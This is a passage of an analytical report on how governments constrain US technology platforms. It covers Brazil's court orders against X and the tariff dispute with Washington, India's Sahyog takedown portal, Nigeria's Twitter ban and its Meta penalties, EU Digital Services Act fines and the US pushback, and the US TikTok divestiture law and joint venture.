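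Platform rules were only one of six complaints, which also covered ethanol, deforestation and Brazil's state-run payment system, Pix, so nobody can say how much of the tariff is a penalty for the court orders. But the orders were clearly part of the reason. When Greer announced the tariff, his first example was the punishment of technology companies "for refusing to censor political speech" (USTR (2026)).

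Brazilian exporters, who had no part in the dispute with X, bear much of the cost. According to Exame's *Governo Lula cobra dos EUA documento para destravar negociações sobre tarifaço* (2026), the 25% tariff applies to about two-fifths of Brazil's exports to the United States, and some of those goods are also subject to a separate 12.5% tariff. Brazil responded by opening a dispute at the World Trade Organization and preparing countermeasures. In November 2026, USTR cited both actions when it proposed a 10% tariff on Brazilian aircraft and a higher duty on sugar.

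The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026) puts the proposed sugar duty at $0.44 to $0.60 a kilogram on imports above the quota. The duty would apply to sugar from every country, because other exporters could otherwise sell more to the United States while Brazil took over their old markets (Estado de Minas' *EUA propõem nova tarifa sobre açúcar e aviões brasileiros* (2026)). A dispute that is partly about Brazilian court orders could therefore hurt sugar growers in other countries. USTR will hold a hearing in January 2027 before it decides.

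### India's blocking orders and the Sahyog portal

India usually gets US platforms to comply without suspending them. In May 2025, during India's fighting with Pakistan, X said that India had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts, in most cases without naming an offending post. X also said that its local staff risked prison if it refused. It hid the accounts from users in India. By banning TikTok in 2020, India had also shown that it would block even a hugely popular service.

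Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act lets the central government order a platform to block material on certain grounds, such as national security, and requires written reasons and a review. Section 79 protects platforms from liability for users' posts, much as Section 230 does in the United States, but a platform loses the protection if it leaves unlawful material up after the government notifies it. Officials now send many of these notices through an online portal called Sahyog.

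The second route is much easier for officials. JURIST's *Social media platform X to challenge Karnataka High Court ruling* (2025) explains that blocking orders under Section 69A come from one of two central ministries. X says that police and other officials across the country can use Sahyog. It told the court that the railways department had demanded the removal of a video of a car driving along a railway track. A platform can ignore such a notice but then risks liability for the post, so it has the same reason to overcomply as companies that fear sanctions penalties.

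X sued in March 2025, arguing that Section 79 only sets a condition for legal protection and gives officials no power to order removals. The Karnataka High Court rejected the argument on 24 September 2025. *Sahyog Portal Not Instrument Of 'Censorship'* (Plumber, 2025) reports that Justice M. Nagaprasanna called Sahyog a way of streamlining communication and denied that it was an instrument of censorship. He also held that only Indian citizens can rely on the Indian constitution's right to free speech. US courts similarly deny First Amendment rights to foreigners abroad, including X's Indian users in India.

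X appealed, but on 22 July 2026 India's Supreme Court paused the appeal and three related cases while it considered the government's request that it hear them instead (Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). A court in Gujarat has also directed X to join the portal, and in August X asked that court to modify the order.

X's own figures suggest that it usually obeys Indian authorities while the lawsuits continue. Mishra reports in *Courts examine Centre's digital takedown powers in Sahyog, FCU cases* that X received 29,118 removal requests from Indian authorities in the first half of 2025 and complied with 26,641 of them, or more than 91%. Some of those posts were surely unlawful. But X says that officials sent many requests without following the blocking procedure, so the high compliance rate could also mean that X has stopped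 checking requests carefully.

### Nigeria's ban on Twitter

In June 2021 Twitter deleted a post in which Nigeria's president, Muhammadu Buhari, threatened separatists by recalling the civil war of 1967–70. Two days later his government suspended Twitter, and telecom companies blocked it. The attorney general threatened to prosecute people who kept using it, which put more pressure on Nigerians than on the company.

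The ban lasted 222 days. When the government lifted it in January 2022, it said that Twitter had agreed to register a company in Nigeria, appoint a representative and pay taxes there. Nigerians still cannot check these claims, because the government has never published the agreement.

SERAP, a Nigerian rights group, had challenged the ban at the court of ECOWAS, the West African bloc. The court quickly issued an interim order against prosecuting people for using Twitter, and in July 2022 it ruled that the ban had violated freedom of expression. The ban had ended six months before the ruling, but the interim order had protected Nigerians while it lasted.

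### WhatsApp's privacy terms

In May 2021 WhatsApp introduced privacy terms that let it share more information with other Meta companies, and Nigerians effectively had to accept them to keep using the service. Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) spent 38 months investigating WhatsApp and Meta, rejected Meta's proposed remedies, and in July 2024 imposed a $220 million penalty.

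The commission found that Meta had shared Nigerians' data without permission and had given them fewer protections than users in some other countries, according to Business Day's *Big Tech's invisible hand in Nigeria* (2026). In early 2021 WhatsApp assured Europeans that Facebook would not use their WhatsApp data to improve its advertising, but it made no such promise to Nigerians. Meta can reasonably attribute part of this gap to differences in written law, but only part, because Nigeria's 2019 data regulation borrowed heavily from the European one. A more likely reason is that Meta had much more to fear from European regulators.

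A Nigerian tribunal upheld the penalty in April 2025 and ordered Meta to restore users' control over how it shares their data (Legit.ng's *WhatsApp, Meta To Pay $220 Million Fines As Tribunal Dismisses Appeal*).

Meta also had leverage. By then it faced three Nigerian penalties worth about $290 million, and MFWA's *Meta threatens to exit Nigeria after $290m fine for ‘violations’* reports that the company warned it might reconsider operating in the country. Meta does not publish its Nigerian revenue, but if it earned $5 a year from each of the country's 51 million WhatsApp users, all three penalties together would cost it less than 14 months' revenue, which is painful but cheaper than leaving for good. The threat was therefore probably a bluff, but a government whose traders depend on WhatsApp might not want to test it.

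One of the other penalties has since been dropped. In February 2025 the Nigeria Data Protection Commission fined Meta $32.8 million and ordered it to get users' specific consent for advertising based on their behaviour. Premium Times obtained the settlement the two sides signed that October and reported its terms in *Inside Nigeria's deal to write off $32.8 million fine against Meta* (2026). The commission gave up the fine and its orders. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, promised in general terms to follow the law and paid the commission's lawyers. In June 2026 the commission launched a two-year data protection programme with Meta's support, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). The programme may do some good, but a regulator that relies on a company's support has a reason to treat that company leniently.

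The $220 million penalty may shrink too. Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026) reports that Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the FCCPC in September 2026.

In the same month, a Lagos judge gave Nigerians part of what the data regulator had given up. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports the judge's ruling that Meta's contract with its users does not entitle it to profile them for advertising. Meta could easily afford the $100,000, but the order to comply within eight weeks could affect how it makes money in Nigeria.

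### Results and costs compared

| Case | Main levers | Result | Cost to users | US reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X in Brazil, 2024 | Frozen accounts, network block, large market | X blocked the accounts, paid its fines and named a representative | More than 21 million lost X for 39 days | Sanctions on Moraes, later lifted; tariffs partly over platform rules |
| X in India, since 2025 | Threats to staff and legal protection, very large market | X met over 91% of requests in early 2025 | Lawful posts may vanish without a hearing | No tariffs or sanctions over the orders |
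| Twitter in Nigeria, 2021–22 | Network block, threats to prosecute users | The government says Twitter agreed to register locally | No lawful access for 222 days | Public condemnation |
| WhatsApp in Nigeria, since 2021 | Penalty and tribunal order | Meta lost its first appeal and sought a settlement | Risk that Meta would leave | No tariffs or sanctions over the penalty |

India demands far more removals than Brazil but has faced much milder consequences. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, offers a partial explanation in Estado de Minas. She says Brazil's position is worse because Moraes ruled against people close to Trump. He also penalised Musk's companies and Rumble, a video platform whose largest shareholder has had business ties with members of Trump's team. Trump has not always objected to foreign governments blocking American platforms. In 2021, while he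 was himself banned from Twitter, he congratulated Nigeria on banning it.

If Harbath is right, the risk a government takes in regulating a US platform depends more on whose speech it suppresses than on how much. Washington has also threatened tariffs over European platform rules, which the next section covers, but the EU has a much larger market with which to resist.

### When state control gives citizens a say

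A platform made to obey an elected government may not be obeying the citizens. That depends on whether elected legislators made the rule, whether users learn of an order against them, whether an independent court can overturn that order, and whom it protects.

Nigeria's Twitter ban did badly by these standards. No legislature had voted for it, and it followed Twitter's deletion of a post by the president. The WhatsApp penalty came from a regulator that applied a 2018 statute and defended its decision before a tribunal, and millions of ordinary users stood to benefit. But the data commission then gave up its own orders in a settlement it did not publish, so Nigerian voters could hardly judge the deal.

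Brazil is harder to assess. Moraes acted against people he accused of undermining an elected government, and President Lula backed him, saying the state would not be intimidated by companies that thought themselves "above the law" (Fortune (2024)). Protecting the result of an election serves voters, even when an unelected judge does it. But according to USTR, Brazilian courts also barred platforms from telling some users about the orders against them, and users cannot appeal orders they do not know about. The 2025 liability ruling also replaced a rule passed by Brazil's Congress, where a bill to regulate platforms had stalled.

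Brazilian voters re-elected Lula in October 2026, three months after the 25% tariff took effect. Exame reports that his government believed Washington wanted Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, to win. The result suggests that American pressure failed to turn voters against the government that resisted it, but it does not prove that they approve of Moraes's orders, since many issues affect an election.

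India's elected parliament passed the law behind Sahyog, and an elected government uses it. But officials can quietly remove criticism of themselves, which makes it harder for voters to judge them at the next election. Indian citizens have a right to free speech that X lacks, and they have sometimes used it successfully. In September 2024, after the comedian Kunal Kamra and others sued, the Bombay High Court struck down rules under which platforms risked losing their legal protection if they left up posts that a government unit had labelled false.

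Kamra has also challenged Sahyog. His case is among those the Supreme Court halted, and in September 2026 the Bombay High Court adjourned it indefinitely (Benwal (2026), in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*). A court may still rule for him, but the halt does not stop officials from using the portal in the meantime.

### Orders that reach other countries

USTR complains that Brazilian courts have sometimes ordered platforms to suspend US residents' profiles worldwide, rather than only hide posts within Brazil. In one dispute, Moraes ordered Rumble to close the account of Allan dos Santos, a Bolsonaro supporter who lives in the United States. Rumble refused, and Moraes blocked the service in Brazil in February 2025. A federal judge in Florida said that Rumble did not have to obey, because Brazil had not delivered the orders through the proper treaty channels.

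There is a practical case for worldwide blocking orders, because if an account is blocked only in Brazil, Brazilians can still see it through a VPN and its owner can go on organising from Florida. But a worldwide order also cuts off a reader in Nairobi, who has as little say over Brazil's Supreme Court as over Meta. *The Platform Question* warns that platforms could also face contradictory legal duties if each country applied its own standards worldwide.

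The American complaint is less persuasive because US rules also apply abroad. A twelve-year-old in Manila cannot join Instagram partly because of an American statute, and Judge Prost in The Hague lost her accounts because of an American sanctions list. Brazil's orders are more objectionable in one respect, since they can silence a speaker worldwide.

The Delhi High Court tried a compromise in 2019, in a case that the yoga guru Baba Ramdev brought against Facebook, Google and Twitter over videos he considered defamatory. It ordered them to remove material worldwide if it was uploaded from India, but only to block it within India if it was uploaded from abroad. This protects people who post from other countries. But if an Indian court wrongly found that a video a whistleblower had uploaded from India was defamatory, the platform would have to delete it everywhere, including in countries where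 a journalist could lawfully have reported on it.

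## The EU Digital Services Act

The European Union has a large and rich market, so US platforms cannot easily ignore its laws. Like the shopkeeper in Kenya, a shopkeeper in Lyon cannot vote in American elections. But she helps elect the European Parliament, and her national government sits in the Council, which must also agree to EU laws. In July 2022 the Parliament passed the Digital Services Act by 539 votes to 54. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act against the largest services, and the Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission. This gives the shopkeeper only slight and indirect influence over Facebook, but Meta cannot abolish it the way Facebook abolished its users' votes in 2012.

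### What the Act requires

The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission's register of these services, *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, gives the companies' own counts of 259 million users each for Facebook and Instagram, 416.6 million for YouTube and 115.1 million for X. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, which has 159.1 million users and which it classes as a search engine.

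The Act regulates how companies deal with illegal posts and with the wider risks their services create. It does not define what is illegal online, according to a Commission explanation reproduced in Kurzy.cz's *Digital Services Act (Questions and Answers)*. National laws and other EU laws do that, so a post can be unlawful in one member state and lawful in another.

Each year a designated company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, harm to children and threats to free expression. It must then reduce those risks, pay an outside auditor to check its work, and publish the results. Scott and Jahangir, who helped to build a searchable library of these documents, call them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026).

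Yearly risk assessments evidently did little to protect people from scam advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's first four assessments all identified the risk, but it stayed largely unchanged, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had neither assessed the risk properly nor done enough about it. People in the EU had seen millions of these advertisements billions of times, some of them with AI-generated images of public figures.

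Meta can now read the Commission's file and reply. If the Commission confirms its finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* estimates the maximum fine at more than €12 billion.

The Act also gives rights to individual users. If Meta removes the Lyon shopkeeper's post, it must tell her why and let her complain. She can then take the dispute to an independent body or to court. According to EU Monitor's *Questions and Answers*, she can also complain to her national authority in her own language and seek compensation. Researchers can demand data to study risks in the EU. The Act thus gives Europeans a combination of standards, information and sanctions that neither the Oversight Board nor voluntary reports provide.

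### The first fines

The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes three violations. One involved the blue checkmark, which Twitter had used to show that it had confirmed who an account belonged to. X kept the symbol but sold it to subscribers, and its reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application.

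X also made its public archive of advertisements hard to use. Its search tool always checked for a result 100 times, at two-second intervals, so even an empty report took three minutes and 20 seconds. A French study found only 58% of the advertisements that a sample of users had seen in the archive. By May 2024, X had rejected 95.8% of researchers' applications for data, some only because the applicant was based outside the EU. The Commission also objected to rejections on that ground, so a researcher in Nairobi can claim X's data to study risks in France but not risks in Kenya.

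None of the three violations concerned a failure to remove posts. But the Commission is still investigating how X handles illegal content, and in January 2026 it opened a new investigation into Grok and X's recommendation systems.

| Company | Main result | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Commission accepted its action plan in July; X's court challenge continues |
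| Temu | €200 million fine, May 2026 | Commission accepted its action plan in October |
| AliExpress | €550 million fine, July 2026 | Called the fine disproportionate and said it was considering its options |
| Meta | No fine; binding promises on reports and appeals, November 2026 | Open cases on scams, disinformation, children and addictive design |
| TikTok | No fine; promises on its advertising archive, December 2025 | Further preliminary findings, most recently in November |

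Under threat of a fine, Meta promised to make it easier to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. Users had needed 11 to 20 clicks to report such content, and Meta must now make the form available within two, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta must also remove prompts urging people to consult a lawyer before reporting content. The Commission made these promises binding on 30 November 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the case, and Meta has four more months to carry them out.

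Companies can also challenge the Commission in the EU's General Court, and they sometimes win. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, and Amazon both failed in 2025 to overturn their designations as very large platforms. But Meta and TikTok won the annulment of the Commission's decisions on their supervision fees, because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set them. X appealed against its fine in February 2026, alleging "grave procedural errors" and prosecutorial bias, according to TAG24's *Elon Musk's X appeals EU's 120-million-euro fine over alleged online content violations*.

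### Disputes outside the platform

Platforms handle most appeals themselves. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that, by the Commission's count, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the companies' own complaint systems in the Act's first two years. The companies reversed about 30% of them, nearly 50 million.

Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, normally for free because platforms pay the costs. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, and more than 65,000 since the centre opened in November 2024. The Oversight Board's trust funded the centre's creation with a grant. The centre hears far more cases than the Board, including appeals over suspended accounts, which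 the Board cannot take.

The centre disagreed with the platform in 74% of the cases where it could see the disputed material, up from 59% in its previous report. Like the Oversight Board's reversal rate, this figure does not measure the platforms' overall error rate. The increase may partly be due to a change in the mix of cases, because scams had become the largest category of eligible disputes.

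In many other cases the centre never sees the material. It asked Google for more than 850 items in that year and received two. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that YouTube had earlier told the centre it lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, using the centre's figures to March 2026, reports that Meta supplied the necessary content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The user wins by default when a platform sends nothing, but when the centre could examine a suspension, it sided with the user only about a third of the time.

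Winning a dispute may not help much either, because the decisions do not bind the platforms. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 2025 reports of several dispute bodies, including User Rights in Berlin. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded. TikTok handled the content in line with the body's view in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta did so in only about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted from Meta less than 7% of the time.

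Some of the authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so both groups have an interest in platforms taking these disputes more seriously. Meta could also argue that a ruling made without seeing the post deserves little weight, but that argument is weak where Meta itself withheld the post. The Oversight Board gives users a more reliable remedy in a few dozen cases a year, because Meta has agreed to obey its rulings on individual posts.

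### How Washington responded

The Trump administration says the Act singles out American companies and censors Americans. Before the Commission announced the fine on X, Vice President JD Vance accused it of planning to punish the company "for not engaging in censorship". TRT World's *EU hits X with $140M fine, risking possible US backlash* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Act, as replying that it "has nothing to do with censorship".

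Vance's description does not fit the three violations in the X decision, but Virkkunen's answer is too sweeping. In August 2024 her predecessor, Thierry Breton, wrote to Musk hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Breton reminded him of his duties under the Act and warned about harmful content that might reach Europeans. The Commission said it had not agreed to the letter's timing or wording. Even so, a European official with a leading role in enforcement had pressured an American company over an interview with an American presidential candidate.

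In August 2025, before the fine, Trump threatened additional tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. On 16 December, 11 days after the fine, the US trade representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named possible targets, including Spotify, SAP and DHL. Like Brazil's sugar growers in the dispute over Moraes's orders, Spotify's staff had no role in the dispute over X's checkmarks.

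On 23 December the State Department announced visa bans on Breton and four people from organisations that campaign against online abuse and disinformation. The four were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Rubio accused the five of leading efforts to make American platforms suppress American opinions. The Commission condemned the bans, and President Emmanuel Macron of France called them intimidation.

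Ahmed, who is British, was living in the United States as a permanent resident. He sued, and on Christmas Day a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him. Breton had much less chance of help from an American court, because judges rarely review visa refusals for foreigners abroad.

The Commission kept enforcing the Act after the bans, fining Temu and AliExpress. These two Chinese companies account for €750 million of the €870 million in fines so far, about 86%. This is good evidence against the claim that the Act targets Americans, but it is also what one would expect if the Commission had become more cautious about fining American companies. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, gives a more innocent explanation, that the Commission has turned its attention to unsafe goods. Investigators found dangerous toys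 and cosmetics still on sale at AliExpress after someone had flagged them.

The Commission has also shown caution in other ways. In *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, Alaphilippe (2026) complains that it announced the X fine in a press release on a Friday afternoon and then refused to publish the decision. The US House Judiciary Committee published it instead, as part of its campaign against the Act. The decision contained little to support a charge of censorship, so the Commission probably hurt its own case by keeping it secret.

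In September 2026 the US Justice Department asked the General Court for permission to support X's appeal. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens, according to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

### Whether Americans have the same complaint

Europeans object that people they cannot vote for make rules that affect them. Americans can turn this argument against the Act in three steps:

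1. People have a complaint when an institution in which they have no say makes rules that bind them or seriously affect them.
2. European institutions make rules that change what Americans can post and see.
3. Americans have no say in those institutions.

Europeans who complain about American rules have already accepted the first premise. The second depends on where the company applies the European rule.

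| European measure | Where it applies | Effect on a user in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Independent dispute bodies | EU | None |
| Hiding a post that breaks German law | Germany | She may lose German readers |
| Court order to remove a post worldwide | Everywhere | She can no longer post or read it |
| Change to a platform's general rules to satisfy the Commission | Everywhere | The new rule binds her |

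If Facebook hides her post only in Germany, she loses some readers, but German voters have at least as good a claim as she does to decide what is lawful there. Vance objects for a different reason. He thinks the EU should protect free speech whoever makes the rules. If he is right, the Act wrongs Europeans most, and they can challenge it in their own courts and elections.

Americans have a much better complaint about worldwide orders. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, sued Facebook over a post that called her a "corrupt oaf". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that EU law did not prevent an Austrian court from ordering Facebook to remove such a post worldwide. An American court would almost certainly have protected the insult as opinion. The Court of Justice had ruled a few days earlier that Google did not have to apply Europe's "right to be forgotten" to its search results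 worldwide. The Act requires authorities to limit the geographical reach of their orders to what is strictly necessary.

The last row of the table is the hardest to judge. The House Judiciary Committee argued in July 2025 that platforms generally have one set of rules worldwide, so European pressure to change those rules also restricts Americans. It cited an exercise from a May 2025 Commission workshop that treated the words "we need to take back our country", posted with an anti-Muslim image, as illegal hate speech. If a platform responded by banning such posts in its worldwide rules, it would also delete them in the United States.

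The Commission could answer that the company chose to apply the ban outside Europe, but Congress could say the same about the minimum age of 13, which American law does not require Meta to impose in Manila. Europeans cannot hold Congress responsible for the worldwide effects of its laws and excuse the Commission for the same thing. Lawmakers are more to blame if they ask for a worldwide rule, or know that a company will probably adopt one, than if it does so unexpectedly.

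Meta's conduct suggests that this pressure has been fairly weak so far. In January 2025, with the Act fully in force, the company loosened its hateful conduct policy for all users, including those in the EU. A change in American politics probably changed what Europeans see on Facebook more than the Act changed what Americans see.

The third premise is true of voting, but Americans are less powerless than it implies. X can challenge the Commission before an independent court. The US government has asked to support X there, and it can also threaten tariffs and refuse visas. The Kenyan shopkeeper has none of these advantages, although a worldwide rule binds her as much as it binds the user in Ohio.

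The symmetrical complaint is therefore valid only against European rules that reach Americans outside Europe. An American who makes it should also accept Judge Prost's complaint about US sanctions, which reached her in The Hague and left her with far fewer ways to respond.

### Who gains from the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, which can happen when companies adopt the rules worldwide or other governments copy them. Bradford argues that companies apply EU rules worldwide when the European market is too valuable to leave, the EU has strict rules and the capacity to enforce them, and running a separate version for other countries would be difficult or expensive.

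That last condition often fails for platforms. A carmaker may find it cheaper to build one engine for every country, but Meta can show users different forms depending on where they are. Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram* reports that the company's new reporting and appeal tools are for users in the EU. Facebook did much the same with privacy in 2018, when it moved 1.5 billion users off their Irish contracts. These two cases suggest that companies keep expensive obligations inside Europe when they can, although the Commission told reporters that European standards usually serve as a benchmark for the rest of the world.

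Changes to a platform's basic design are more likely to spread beyond Europe. If Meta had to verify the identity of everyone who advertised to Europeans, it would already have the software to do the same in Kenya. Using it there would make it harder for a fraudster to impersonate the Kenyan shopkeeper and cheat her customers. But Meta would lose some advertising revenue by extending the check, and no European regulator would make it do so.

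A rule confined to Europe could even make people elsewhere worse off. The Commission found that a high percentage of the baby toys it tested from Temu posed a medium or high safety risk. News Ghana's *EU Fines Temu €200m Over Dangerous Baby Products* notes that many Ghanaians also shop on Temu, while Ghana tests imports less systematically than the EU. If Temu hid a dangerous toy only from Europeans, its seller would have more reason to look for buyers in Ghana. Removing the toy everywhere would let Ghanaian parents benefit from the Commission's laboratory tests too.

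People outside the EU may also benefit from the information the Act makes public. A journalist in Accra can read Meta's published risk assessments and the Commission's findings about Temu, and ask the companies why they do not offer people in Ghana the same protection as people in the EU. But the Act covers only risks in the EU, so it does not require Meta to assess whether Facebook is spreading calls to kill people in Ethiopia.

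When another country copies the law, its people may get their own regulator. SRF's *Facebook und Co. löschen Hassrede oft nicht* reports that Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has no comparable dispute body for most complaints, but its government is preparing a law on large platforms. Swiss voters can influence that law and can force a referendum on it if enough of them sign a petition.

Less democratic countries may copy the Act's powers without its safeguards. Germany passed a law in 2017 that threatened large platforms with fines if they failed to remove unlawful posts quickly. Jacob Mchangama and Joelle Fiss found in *The Digital Berlin Wall* (2019) that at least 13 countries, including Russia and Venezuela, had since adopted or proposed broadly similar rules. Those governments hardly needed Germany's example to censor speech, but they could now cite a democracy as their model. A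 dissident in Venezuela could face a stricter law with no independent court to challenge it in.

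## The US law against foreign control of TikTok

In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to give up control of the video service or lose the American market, where it had more than 170 million users. The law gave other governments a model to copy, as a German law had in 2017. Unusually, Americans were the foreign users of the platform, and China was its home state.

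### What the 2024 Act requires

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act as part of *Public Law 118-50* (2024), which also funded military aid to Ukraine. The Act covers ByteDance and TikTok by name. It also lets the President designate other content-sharing apps that have more than a million monthly users and are controlled by a foreign adversary, if he finds that they pose a significant threat to national security. He must first publish a notice and report to Congress.

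The foreign adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as under an adversary's control if it is based in one of those countries, if people or companies based there own at least 20% of it, or if they direct it.

The Act works mainly by restricting the companies that deliver an app to its users. App stores may not distribute or update a covered app in the United States, and hosting firms may not keep it running for users there. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each user who gets access because of a violation, which for 170 million users comes to $850 billion. Users face no penalty.

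An app can avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture". The President must determine that the sale ends the adversary's control and rules out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. TikTok had until 19 January 2025 to divest. The President could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place.

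The Act also required TikTok to give American users a copy of their data on request before any ban, which would have made it a little easier for them to leave the platform.

### How the Supreme Court upheld it

TikTok, ByteDance and groups of users argued that the Act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A federal appeals court rejected their challenge in December 2024, reasoning that the government had acted "solely to protect that freedom from a foreign adversary nation", as Fortune (2024) reported. The court accepted two justifications for the Act, that China could collect Americans' data and that it could secretly manipulate what they saw. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) reached the same result without dissent but relied only on the data collection justification.

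The justices first considered whether the First Amendment applied, since the Act regulates who controls a company rather than what anyone says. They assumed without deciding that it did. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held that it did, because TikTok expresses itself by selecting videos and the Act burdens that activity.

The Court next had to choose how strictly to review the law. If a law targets speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny: they presume the law unconstitutional, and the government must prove that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces only intermediate scrutiny, so it must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Court chose intermediate scrutiny because TikTok could not escape the Act by showing different videos, and because the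 goal of keeping personal data from China has nothing to do with what the videos say.

If a user let TikTok read her phone's contact list, the company could collect the names, photos and job titles of people who had never used the app. Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist intelligence work and to give the government access to private data. US officials feared that China would use TikTok's data to track federal employees or blackmail people.

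TikTok answered that China was unlikely to do this because it had better ways to spy. The Court did not ask for proof that China had ever obtained American users' data through ByteDance. It deferred to Congress's prediction as a reasonable inference from the public evidence and did not consider the classified evidence.

TikTok also proposed milder measures, such as warnings to users, limits on data sharing and a security agreement it had negotiated with the government. Under intermediate scrutiny, Congress did not have to choose the mildest measure that might work. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral but agreed that the alternatives were inadequate. A warning to users, for example, would not protect the people in their contact lists.

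The concern about manipulation carried much more legal risk for the government than the concern about data. A law meant to stop China from changing what Americans watch arguably regulates content, so the Court could have applied strict scrutiny, especially after its ruling on feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* six months earlier. Gorsuch wrote that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion". The majority avoided the problem by finding that Congress would have passed the Act because of the data concern alone.

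That finding is the least convincing part of the ruling. The Court said that Congress's own report, *House Report 118-417*, focused overwhelmingly on data, but the report also warns that adversaries can use such apps to push propaganda on Americans. The Act's ban on cooperation over the algorithm looks like a response to that danger. The government explained the ban by saying that ByteDance trained the algorithm in China on American users' data, so sharing the algorithm meant sharing the data too.

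The Court emphasised the "inherent narrowness" of its decision and said that a law against any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

### A year of delays

President Biden said he would not enforce the deadline, which fell on his last full day in office (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). TikTok went offline anyway but returned before many users had missed it, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025).

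President Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to penalise the companies that served TikTok. According to a petition reported by Net Influencer, he granted five extensions between January and September 2025. The petition alleges that he never made the required certification to Congress. According to PYMNTS, his attorney general told companies they would not be liable. Technology companies that close a sanctioned judge's account to avoid a fine carried a banned app, despite the risk of far larger penalties, because the executive branch had promised not to penalise them.

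### The joint venture

On 22 January 2026, a year and three days after the deadline, TikTok transferred part of its American business to a joint venture.

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle, a US cloud company | 15% |
| Silver Lake, a US private equity firm | 15% |
| MGX, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi | 15% |
| Other investors | 35.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors would hold nearly a third of the company, so most of the "other investors" were not new to TikTok. ByteDance's share is just below the Act's 20% limit. According to Caixin Global (2026), a sovereign wealth fund backs MGX. The Act permits this because the United Arab Emirates is not on the list of adversaries.

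Control of the algorithm is a separate question from ownership of the company. NDTV Profit's *TikTok To Pay $400 Million To Settle DOJ Child Privacy Case* describes the algorithm as leased from ByteDance, which also keeps TikTok's advertising business and online shop. The venture moderates content for American users and retrains the algorithm on their data. Oracle stores that data and reviews the source code. CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban* reports that TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, sits on the venture's board and that Americans can still see videos from the rest of the world.

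Whether the lease creates a forbidden "operational relationship" probably depends on terms the public has not seen. The two companies might need little cooperation if ByteDance handed over one copy of the code and the venture developed it alone, but it is hard to see how they could avoid cooperating if the venture relies on ByteDance for updates. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, complained that the White House had given "virtually no details", according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress*. The Republican chairman of the House committee on China asked whether China could still influence the algorithm.

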